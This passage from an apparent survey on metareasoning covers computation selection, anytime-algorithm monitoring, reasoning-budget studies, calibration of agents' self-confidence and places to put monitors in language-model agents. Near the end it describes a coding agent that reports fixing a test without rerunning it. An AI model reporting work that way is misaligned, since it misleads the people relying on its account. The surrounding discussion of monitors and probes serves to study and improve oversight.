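The formula treats c as the last thing the agent computes before it acts. An agent that judges every computation this way can overlook useful combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot that comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. It has time for two of these tests, and where two answers are possible, each is equally likely:

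| Test | Staircase | Hole | Canyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot inside a building? | Yes or no | No | No |
| Does a dropped object make a sound when it lands? | Yes | Yes or no | No |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

Dropping an object and looking for a way around can identify the gap only when combined. Silence rules out a staircase and a way around rules out a canyon, which leaves the hole. A robot that judges tests one at a time gives each of these a value of zero. It starts with the building test, which is worth 1/3, and stops if the answer is no. The best plan, worth 5/12, is to drop an object first, then run the building test if the robot hears a sound and look for a way around if it doesn't.

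In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald call the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello used it anyway, and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

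### Thinking as a series of decisions

To account for combinations, *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is the list of computation results so far. In each state, the agent can either perform another computation or stop and take the action that looks best. Its total is the value of that action minus a fixed amount c for each computation performed. The best policy has the highest average total.

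Suppose the robot knows a route that works 70 percent of the time and has discovered a new one, for which it considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it simulates the new route n times and succeeds s times, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single simulation can't change the robot's choice. Two successes raise it to 3/4, which is 0.05 better than the known route. They occur with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so a plan to run up to two simulations improves the robot's chances by about 0.017 on average, before costs. The robot needs the second simulation only if the first succeeds, so it runs 1.5 on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.011.

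Hay and colleagues prove that an agent that judges computations one at a time never keeps thinking when the best policy would stop. However, it often stops too early. They also prove that under the best policy, the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Perfect information about order B was worth 3 parcels, so if c is half a parcel per computation, the robot should do no more than six computations on average.

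In a particular case, the agent may still use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. For example, if a simulated success and a simulated failure cancel out, the agent is back to the beliefs it started with. If running another simulation was worthwhile with those beliefs before, it still is, since the agent can't recover the computation it has already used.

Because the best policy is often too slow to compute, Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but assumes they will all be about the same action. In a test with 25 options, it did significantly better than the one-step rule and several other methods. They also modified a Go program to choose which first moves to simulate by estimating the value of the information. On a 9-by-9 board, the modified program won up to 64 percent of its games against the original.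 It stopped early when more simulations seemed unlikely to change its move, and saved the remaining simulations for later moves.

### When to stop and how often to check

Many planners are anytime algorithms, which give a usable answer whenever the agent stops them and generally a better one the longer they run. A route planner, for example, might start with a rough route and gradually shorten it. The agent has to decide when a better answer is no longer worth the wait.

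If the algorithm's progress is predictable, the agent can set a time limit in advance. If not, it can check the progress as the algorithm runs. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, show how to make the best use of such checks. Let U(q, t) be the worth of having an answer of quality q at time t. From earlier runs, designers estimate Pr(q′ | q, Δt), the probability that the quality will go from q to q′ in a further time Δt. The value of the best policy is then

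V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ_q′ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }.

The agent stops if the first term is at least as large as the second, and otherwise continues. Since V also appears on the right, the calculation takes later decisions into account. A computer can work backwards from the latest possible time and store the decisions in a table, so the agent only has to look them up.

This version assumes that checking is free. If each check costs C, the agent must also choose how long to run the algorithm before the next check, or whether to run it for a set time and then stop without checking:

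V(q, t) = max over Δt of { Σ_q′ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) U(q′, t + Δt), Σ_q′ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) − C }.

Suppose the robot has a route worth 10 points, and the best possible route is worth 30. Each minute of planning has a 20 percent chance of finding the better route and lowers the robot's score by one point. If checks didn't lower the score, the robot would do best to check every minute, and it would average 25 points. The table shows its average if each check also lowers the score by one point.

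| When the robot checks | Average points |
|---|---|
| Never, and it stops after 7 minutes | 18.8 |
| Every minute | 20.0 |
| Every 3 minutes | 21.8 |
| Every 5 minutes | 21.1 |
| Every 10 minutes | 17.7 |

Frequent checks use a lot of computation, but with rare checks the planner keeps running long after it has found the better route. The Marsworld agents faced a similar trade-off when they checked their expectations.

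An agent deciding whether to keep thinking sometimes needs to look only one step ahead. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this is optimal if checks take negligible time, improvements get smaller as the answer gets better, and each further delay does at least as much harm as the last. But many algorithms make little progress for a while and then improve suddenly. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein tested Hansen and Zilberstein's methods on a planner that looks for the shortest tour of 50 to 90 cities. The one-step version lost 34 to 57 percent of the achievable utility on average, while the version that took later decisions into account lost about 2 to 4 percent.

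Designers often have to solve more than a thousand problems to estimate the probabilities for these methods. Svegliato and colleagues instead predict an algorithm's progress from the current run, which reduced the loss to between 1 and 2 percent. Even so, an agent may not be able to tell how good an answer is by checking it. A 250-kilometre tour could be the shortest possible for one set of cities and far too long for another, and the agent can't tell which without knowing the length of the shortest tour.

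### The difficulty of finding the best policy

An agent with several problems also has to divide its thinking time between them. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It can save the most, 2.5 units, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. If it had one more hour, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units.

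They prove this problem is NP-complete, even if the company can predict exactly how much each hour will save. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only moderately with its size. The company's problem is much easier if each further hour spent on a city saves less than the one before. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, even if each evaluation is a single test with two possible results. Choosing tests to identify a situation, as the robot does at the gap, is PSPACE-hard in general, and researchers believe such problems are harder still.

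A more favourable result may not help in practice. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) examines a common type of planning problem for which optimal metareasoning takes at most polynomially longer than planning, but it still calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" because the extra time is too large to ignore. The agent would have to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which leads to a regress like the one about monitors. Deciding when to check a plan's preconditions is also hard. According to *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, even three-step plans were very hard for the best methods of the time. The paper proposes solving the problem for each precondition separately and combining the results.

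Conitzer and Sandholm don't consider their results an argument against metareasoning. An agent can use an approximation such as the blinkered policy, or its designers can do the difficult calculations in advance, as Hansen and Zilberstein do. The agent can also learn, from experience, when further thought is likely to help. *Learning to select computations* (2017) provides a framework for this by treating the agent's beliefs as states and its computations as actions.

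### Language models that choose how long to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token takes time and money, so choosing how long to reason is a metareasoning decision. But a longer chain of thought doesn't always improve the answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens by cutting models off or adding the word "Wait" when they tried to finish early. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, further reasoning turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. This happened earlier on easier problems. Stopping in time can therefore improve accuracy as well as save tokens, though a model that is forced to continue may reason differently from one that chooses to.

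One approach is to choose how long to reason before starting. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin each response by choosing between almost no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, it used 2,811 tokens per problem instead of 4,796, a reduction of 41 percent, while its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. It saved about 142,000 tokens for each correct answer lost, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer. On GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems, the model used 76 percent fewer tokens.

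A model can also decide during reasoning whether to continue. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a separate policy that reads the reasoning so far and estimates whether the expected improvement justifies using more tokens. This resembles Hansen and Zilberstein's method, but uses a learned policy instead of a table. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also accounts for the computation needed to ask the model for provisional answers during reasoning. Its method can stop either by accepting the current answer or by giving up on a problem that seems unsolvable within the budget.

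Shortening a model's reasoning can make it less accurate. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a training budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of a model's reasoning, but accuracy on one test fell from 60.4 to 52.9 percent. With a single budget of 2,048 tokens for all problems, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on those that had previously needed fewer than 512 tokens but fell by 5.9 points on those that had needed 2,048 to 4,095.

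More reasoning helps little when the error comes from something other than the reasoning. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear link between the length of reasoning and accuracy on tests of visual perception, where a model that has misread an image may reason from the mistake. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found that models also fail to ration their computation across questions.

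Good metareasoning can mean thinking more. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) explicitly decides which work is worth doing next. Across four benchmarks and three models, it outperformed the same models without this step in every comparison at the main budget settings. It used more of its budget than they did, and often kept improving after they had levelled off.

### Planning at every step or after a failure

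Language-model agents also have to decide how often to plan. Many reason before every action, which lets them respond to each result but requires a new model call each time. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that agents did better when they planned at intervals than when they always or never planned. Constant planning made their behaviour unstable. In the same study, agents were then trained to choose for themselves when to plan.

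*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on questions that require several searches of a database or of Wikipedia. One chose a single tool call at a time, while the other wrote a complete plan in advance and replanned only if a call failed. The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions, running each combination three times. The table shows some of the results, including the two where step-by-step planning had its largest advantages.

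| Questions and model | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, planning ahead | Input tokens, step by step | Input tokens, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 90.1% | 97,239 | 21,144 |
| GraphQ, GPT-4.1-mini | 54.0% | 53.5% | 32,665 | 20,535 |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 69.1% | 84.5% | 51,923 | 14,493 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 57.2% | 31,737 | 22,017 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 61.5% | 51.7% | 33,917 | 23,911 |

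Planning ahead was more accurate in 11 of the 20 comparisons and less accurate in 9, usually by a small margin. It always used fewer input tokens, because the step-by-step agent rereads the instructions and tool descriptions before each call. It saved the most input tokens on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools to describe. However, planning ahead produced more output tokens with every model except GPT-5-mini, so how much money it saves depends on the prices of input and output tokens.

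Frequent monitoring also did not stop the agent from repeating an action it had seen fail, as the robot did at the locked door. On HotpotQA, an agent using Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5 percent of tasks when it worked step by step, compared with 5.9 percent when it planned ahead. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable, these rates rose to 66.9 and 13.9 percent. Otani and colleagues suspect that planning ahead helps because an agent that has to rewrite the whole remaining plan is more likely to reconsider its strategy.

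These results depend on detecting failures easily. The agents that planned ahead replanned only when a tool reported an error or returned no valid result. If a search returns a plausible but wrong answer, an agent of this kind continues with its plan, whereas a step-by-step agent at least reads the answer before choosing its next action. The questions were also well defined, and Otani and colleagues think step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory tasks, where the agent needs to see some results before it can write a sensible plan.

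## Judging one's own competence

An agent that can't do a task won't succeed by thinking about it for longer. It would do better to give the task to someone else, but to know that, it has to judge its own competence. Agents can make three different judgments of this kind:

- Whether an answer just given is right. The delivery robot reads a smudged label as "room 2" and estimates the chance that it read the number correctly.
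- Whether it can do a task it hasn't tried. Someone asks the robot to take a parcel to a building it has never entered.
- Whether a task under way will succeed. The robot is halfway there and has already taken two wrong turns.

An agent has different evidence about its competence before, during and after a task. Before the task, it has only the description and its record on similar tasks. During the task, it can see its progress so far, but quick progress may not help it predict an obstacle at the end, such as a locked door. After giving an answer, it can inspect that answer.

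### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well that confidence separates the tasks the agent will complete from those it will fail.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it will fail. Suppose it says "70 percent" before each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 70 of them. A colleague who offers to take over the 30 it will fail can't identify them, because the agent gave the same estimate for every task. A second agent says "99 percent" before the 70 tasks it will complete and "95 percent" before the 30 it will fail. It is badly overconfident, but the colleague could use its estimates to identify all 30 failures in advance.

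Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give formulas for the usual measures. To calculate the expected calibration error, they group N predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence, c̄_b, with its success rate, ȳ_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. For discrimination they use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If ties count as half, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

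| | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Says 99% or 95% | 0.28 | 1 | 0.27 |

The first agent has the better Brier score, but the second is easier to improve because someone who knows the second agent's record can read its "95 percent" as "will fail". Reinterpreting the first agent's estimates in this way doesn't help.

### Attempt or delegate

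Suppose a success is worth 10 points, a failure loses 20 and delegating the task is worth 2. If the agent's chance of success is p, an attempt is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

on average. This exceeds 2 only if p is above 22/30, or about 73 percent. An agent that believes its chance is 90 percent expects 7 points and makes the attempt. If its true chance is 60 percent, it gets −2 on average, 4 points less than it would have got by delegating. Underconfidence also loses points. An agent that believes 60 percent when the truth is 90 delegates and gets 2 instead of 7.

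With these values, the agent that always reports 70 percent confidence delegates everything and averages 2 points per task. The agent that reports 99 or 95 percent attempts everything and averages 1. Either would average 7.6 if it attempted only the 70 tasks it can do and delegated the rest. The second agent could do this by raising its threshold to 97 percent, but only if somebody had noticed that it reports 99 percent for tasks it can do and 95 percent for those it can't.

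The helper may also fail. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior language-model agent that can hand a question to a senior one at any step. The junior tries to minimise

C = E[κτ + γ·1{escalate} + L·1{final answer wrong}],

where τ is the number of steps it takes before stopping, κ is the cost of each step, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Once the junior has finished reasoning, escalation is worthwhile if L(q − p) > γ, where q is the senior's chance of being right. With L = 20, γ = 3 and q = 0.95, the junior should escalate if p is below 0.80. If the senior is right only 70 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.55.

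The junior still has to estimate p. It can use signals such as the entropy of its next-token distribution, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. But low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the junior has to learn from past outcomes how well each signal predicts one.

### Confidence as a second inference

In *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, Fleming and Daw model how people judge a decision they have just made. They treat confidence as an inference people make about their own decision, much as they would about someone else's.

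Let d be the true state of the world, either −1 (left) or 1 (right). The decision depends on an internal signal X_act, and the person chooses right if X_act > 0. Confidence depends on another signal, X_conf. Both signals are noisy readings of d, and their errors have a correlation ρ. If a is the choice and Σ describes the noise and the correlation, confidence is

z = P(a = d | X_conf, a, Σ).

In simpler "first-order" models, X_conf and X_act are the same signal. A person who chose the right-hand option because the signal favored it can never conclude that the left-hand option was more likely, so confidence never falls below 50 percent. But people often notice a mistake immediately after making it. Models with two signals can account for this because X_conf can contradict the choice.

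Suppose a robot has to decide which of two doors is open. Its two signals, X_act and X_conf, have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. It chooses the right-hand door based on X_act, but X_conf is −1. Taken alone, this second reading gives the right-hand door a 12 percent chance of being open. But the choice is also evidence, because X_act leads to the correct door 84 percent of the time. Combining the two raises the robot's confidence to 42 percent, which is still low enough that it should suspect a mistake.

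If the two signals are equally noisy and their errors are perfectly correlated, the model reduces to the first-order one and the robot can't detect its own mistakes. A monitor that gets all its information from the process it monitors has this weakness.

In simulations, the model accounted for both confidence and error detection, which researchers had mostly studied separately. It can also explain why some people judge their decisions better or worse than they make them. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex can distinguish objects well above chance but can't tell how well they are doing. Psychologists measure such differences by dividing the sensitivity of a person's confidence, meta-d′, by the sensitivity of their decisions, d′. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the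 information behind the decision, and a ratio above 1 means that it uses extra information. Researchers have applied similar ratios to language models, but mostly with multiple-choice questions.

### Robots that assess themselves

A robot's chance of success depends on more than one signal, and a single number may hide the reason for its doubts. Matthew Aitken, Brett Israelsen and Nisar Ahmed therefore developed factorized machine self-confidence, which divides a robot's confidence into five parts:

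- whether it has interpreted the user's request correctly
- whether its model and data suit the environment
- whether its planner finds good solutions to this kind of problem
- how good the outcomes are that it expects from its plan
- how well it has done in similar situations before

The delivery robot might have a good map and planner but predict that it will arrive late whatever it does. The user could then extend the deadline, which would not help if the map were wrong.

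*Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) presents a score for the planner. In simulations of an unmanned vehicle navigating, the score changed as intended across different planners, settings and environments. This shows that the score responds to the right things, but not that it improves decisions about when to send the vehicle out.

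*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam et al., 2022) describes how a robot can judge its competence by checking the assumptions behind its behaviour. A navigation program may depend, for instance, on the map being accurate and the wheels not slipping. The robot measures how well such assumptions hold and uses this, together with its past experience, to estimate its chance of success. It can do this before, during and after a task. The method assessed a robot's limits effectively in a navigation task. The robot can still fail unexpectedly if an assumption that its designers didn't think to check is false.

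Competence-aware systems learn how much independence they can handle. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with several levels of autonomy: leaving an action to a person, asking for approval, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The robot learns from human feedback which level suits each situation, and its planner penalizes reliance on human help. If people always approve when it asks to push open a light door but take over at heavy ones, it can stop asking about light doors. In experiments with robot delivery and autonomous driving, adjusting autonomy made the systems more efficient overall. The method depends on good feedback, since a supervisor who approves everything could teach the robot to act alone on tasks it can't do reliably.

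### Predicting failure before or after planning

MIDCA can delegate a suspended goal, such as one it lacks the resources to achieve, before trying to plan for it. Cox and colleagues add that the agent must explain to the helper why it needs help and negotiate for it. They cite an experiment by Gogineni, Kondrakunta and Cox as evidence that such delegation is beneficial.

A suspended goal is a less precise signal than a probability. From it, the agent can infer that something is wrong, but not whether its chance of success is 60 or 80 percent, and in the example above that difference determines whether it should delegate.

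An agent can also keep the goal and look for weak points in a finished plan. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019) propose this for MIDCA in *Anticipatory Thinking*. In their example, an agent plans eight moves across a grid with sandpits, where wind may blow it off course. Each move depends on the agent being able to move, but nothing in the plan restores that ability if the agent loses it. The meta-level searches for events that could remove the ability and finds four points where the wind could blow the agent into a pit.

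An agent that falls into a pit needs three actions to dig itself out. Buying and packing a grappling hook takes two actions, but each escape then takes only one. The hook is therefore worth taking if the agent expects to fall in more than once. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer suggest a way to score such precautions but report no experiment.

### Language models' predictions before a task

Researchers usually measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a number. The number may not reflect the model's internal state, but its accuracy still matters to anyone who relies on it.

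In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a programming task that earned the model $1 if it succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The model saw the results of the jobs it had already accepted. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

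GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after its failures and continued to earn about nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it benefit from its existing ability to tell the tasks apart. That ability, measured by AUROC, did not improve. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but they made poor decisions because those estimates were too high, as in the example of the agent that believes its chance of success is 90 percent when it is 60.

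These two experiments had to be run with the models' reasoning turned off, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before making its "prediction". Longer tasks avoid this problem, since an agent can't complete them without using its tools.

### Predictions during and after a task

Barkan and colleagues also ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their discrimination improved in the early steps, when their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete. Discrimination then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. The reasoning models did no better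 than the rest.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, could read the code but not run it, and estimated whether the first would succeed. Each cell in the table gives the second agent's average prediction, expected calibration error and AUROC.

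| When the agent predicted | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70%, 0.35, 0.62 | 99%, 0.77, 0.53 | 64%, 0.38, 0.64 |
| Halfway through | 63%, 0.32, 0.51 | 80%, 0.58, 0.64 | 37%, 0.19, 0.52 |
| After the attempt | 73%, 0.42, 0.58 | 77%, 0.66, 0.51 | 61%, 0.37, 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs | 61%, 0.30, 0.55 | 62%, 0.53, 0.57 | 47%, 0.24, 0.64 |

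All three models discriminated slightly better before the attempt than after it, although they had less information then. A plausible-looking solution may have raised their confidence even when it was wrong. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between these AUROC values are not statistically significant. The main result is that all of them are low.

Halfway through the tasks, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was close to its actual success rate because it was losing confidence generally, not because it had learned which attempts were failing. Its estimates fell during 97 percent of the tasks, and fell at least as far on those it went on to complete as on those it failed. By three-quarters of the way through, it predicted a success rate of only 17 percent.

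Asking the agent to look for bugs before it judged a solution improved calibration for every model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so simply rescaling its original estimates would have done better, giving a calibration error of 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell further on bad solutions, which suggests they were finding real faults, though the difference was not significant.

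The type of task also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models research hard questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. Once an agent had finished, its stated confidence predicted whether its answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and the agents' average confidence was 77 percent although only 31 percent of their attempts succeeded. The calibration error fell from 0.46 halfway through to 0.34 at the end, so the agents were still very overconfident even when their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well.

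Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of their question sets, 87 percent of runs included at least one, and the average was 8.5. An agent's confidence in a line of search predicts little about the final answer if the agent is about to abandon that line. Agents working at a command line changed direction less often, probably because their actions alter files and limit what they can do next. Their confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

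These values are higher than most of Kaddour and colleagues' results at the halfway point, although both studies used computing tasks. The tasks and models differed, and in Li and colleagues' study the working agent judged itself. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

For research tasks, an early warning based on confidence would be nearly useless. Stopping every run with confidence below 90 percent at the halfway point would catch 96 percent of the failures, but only 64 percent of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 62 percent of all runs. Applying the same threshold at the end would catch 76 percent of the failures, and 88 percent of the flagged runs would be failures. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that restarting after a finished run with low confidence gave more correct answers than making the agent reconsider during the run, for a similar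 number of steps.

Signals other than stated confidence might work better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that training a separate program to predict success from the whole run, including how confidence changes along the way, improves both calibration and discrimination. However, when Li and colleagues combined five measures of uncertainty, the result was no better than stated confidence alone at any stage.

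### Training an agent to predict failure

An agent can also learn to predict its own success from the outcomes of its attempts, as MAGELLAN did in order to choose which goals to practise. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of a task. At the end, each statement earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

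1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. With a true chance of 20 percent, an agent that says so earns 0.84 on average, and one that says 90 percent earns 0.35.

Hathidara tested the method in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks where the agent succeeded about 20 percent of the time. With four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, since its average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. An agent that always stated the average success rate would also be well calibrated.

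Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. This number combines the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones with the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara separated the two and found that the gain came from the first. The agent recognised difficult tasks earlier, even before seeing the result of its first action, but it did not become detectably better at telling which of its attempts at a task would fail. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, it did improve at this in the early steps.

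Recognising hard tasks at the start may be enough for an agent to decide whether to delegate, but to decide whether to abandon an attempt and try again, it needs to judge how that particular attempt is going.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are generally better calibrated, but they are not consistently better at discrimination, which means telling the tasks they have failed from the ones they have completed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked for their confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, it did not improve noticeably, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

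Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty tests. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent that was confident and correct could still be counted as overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, and the agents' calibration looked much better on these than on the full set.

Models' ability to judge their own competence also varies with size and developer. In Barkan and colleagues' test of short programming tasks, only the Claude models became better at predicting their success as their general ability increased. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests confidence in answers to single questions, found that larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result in a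 study that included the older Gemini 2.5 models.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested still newer models on a related judgment, how long their own work takes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated the time they would need, whereas people tend to underestimate it. When asked to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5 percent of it in 63 percent of runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. The models also relied on outside evidence of time. When the researchers removed time information from the record of a run, the typical error in estimating its length grew about fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable.

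## Self-monitoring in agents built on language models

An agent that can estimate its chance of success must still notice when a step goes wrong and respond. MIDCA has a separate component for this, but a basic language-model agent has only two parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls them the model and the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. Neither part automatically checks how the whole run is going, so developers must decide where to put such a check.

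### Four places for a monitor

Suppose a user asks an agent to order ink cartridges from the cheapest supplier. The agent looks up a price, and a faulty tool returns −12 dollars. The reply has the right format, so the software raises no error. Unless something catches the mistake, the agent will conclude that this supplier is the cheapest and place the order.

If a tool returns a negative price, the model may write in its reasoning that a price can't be negative and then try another tool. This check needs no extra model call, but it relies on the same process that has just accepted the price.

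The harness can instead make a separate call to a second model, or to the same model with a different prompt, to check the proposed order for mistakes. This reviewer can block the order before it goes out. Each review adds to the cost, though, and a reviewer that runs on the same model may make the same mistake.

A program that monitors the whole run can apply fixed rules, for example that prices must be positive or that the agent must not repeat an identical failed call more than twice. Such rules need almost no computation, but they catch only the errors they were written to detect. If the faulty tool returned 12 dollars instead of −12, the price would pass the check.

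The last place is the network's internal activity. As the model processes the price, its layers produce activations, long lists of numbers. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a particular pattern in these numbers. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) describes probes as a widely used way to detect misbehaviour. A probe might show that the model represents the price as odd even if its written output doesn't mention this. The harness would still have to act on that signal, for instance by pausing the order.

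### Reflexion and its successors

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known early agent that reviews its own work. After a failed attempt, it writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In the cartridge example, Reflexion could learn to distrust the price tool, but only after receiving feedback that the order had failed.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reviews several later approaches. CRITIC (2024) uses external tools to check a model's output. Without such outside information, models that try to correct themselves can make their answers worse. Reinforced Agent (2026) has a second model review each tool call before the agent makes it. PALADIN trains agents on examples of failure and recovery so that they need less help from the harness.

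Researchers often call this kind of reflection and revision metacognition, although Liu and colleagues note that it only loosely matches the term's meaning in psychology. An agent can revise one answer after another without checking whether it is making progress on the task as a whole.

### A test for the second layer

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. They give an agent separate scores from 0 to 1 for how well it responds to context, remembers, coordinates its tools, adapts to feedback and monitors itself. To meet the last criterion, an agent needs a monitor that tracks the run's progress and a controller that intervenes when the monitor finds a problem. Retry loops like Reflexion's come close to meeting it, but they usually revise a local answer without changing the rest of the run.

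Upreti and colleagues propose measuring self-monitoring by varying task difficulty, including some impossible tasks, and asking the agent to predict its own results. They would then check whether its confidence matches its success rate, whether it spends more computation on tasks it considers harder, and whether it notices failures and changes strategy without being told.

In one of their examples, a coding agent has to fix a failing test and changes a "<" to "<=". The test now fails for a different reason, so the agent edits the file again and accidentally restores the original "<". It then reports that it has fixed the test, without rerunning it. Each step looks reasonable in isolation, which is why the whole run matters. Upreti and colleagues attribute these faults to memory, planning and control flow, but a simple monitor could have blocked the report by checking whether the test had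 passed since the last edit.

Upreti and colleagues say that self-monitoring requires a layer above the agent's ordinary loop, but they calculate the score from behaviour alone and apply it to agents of any design. An agent could therefore score well without such a layer. For example, if harder questions are usually longer, a model that simply reasons for longer about long questions would seem to be regulating its computation.

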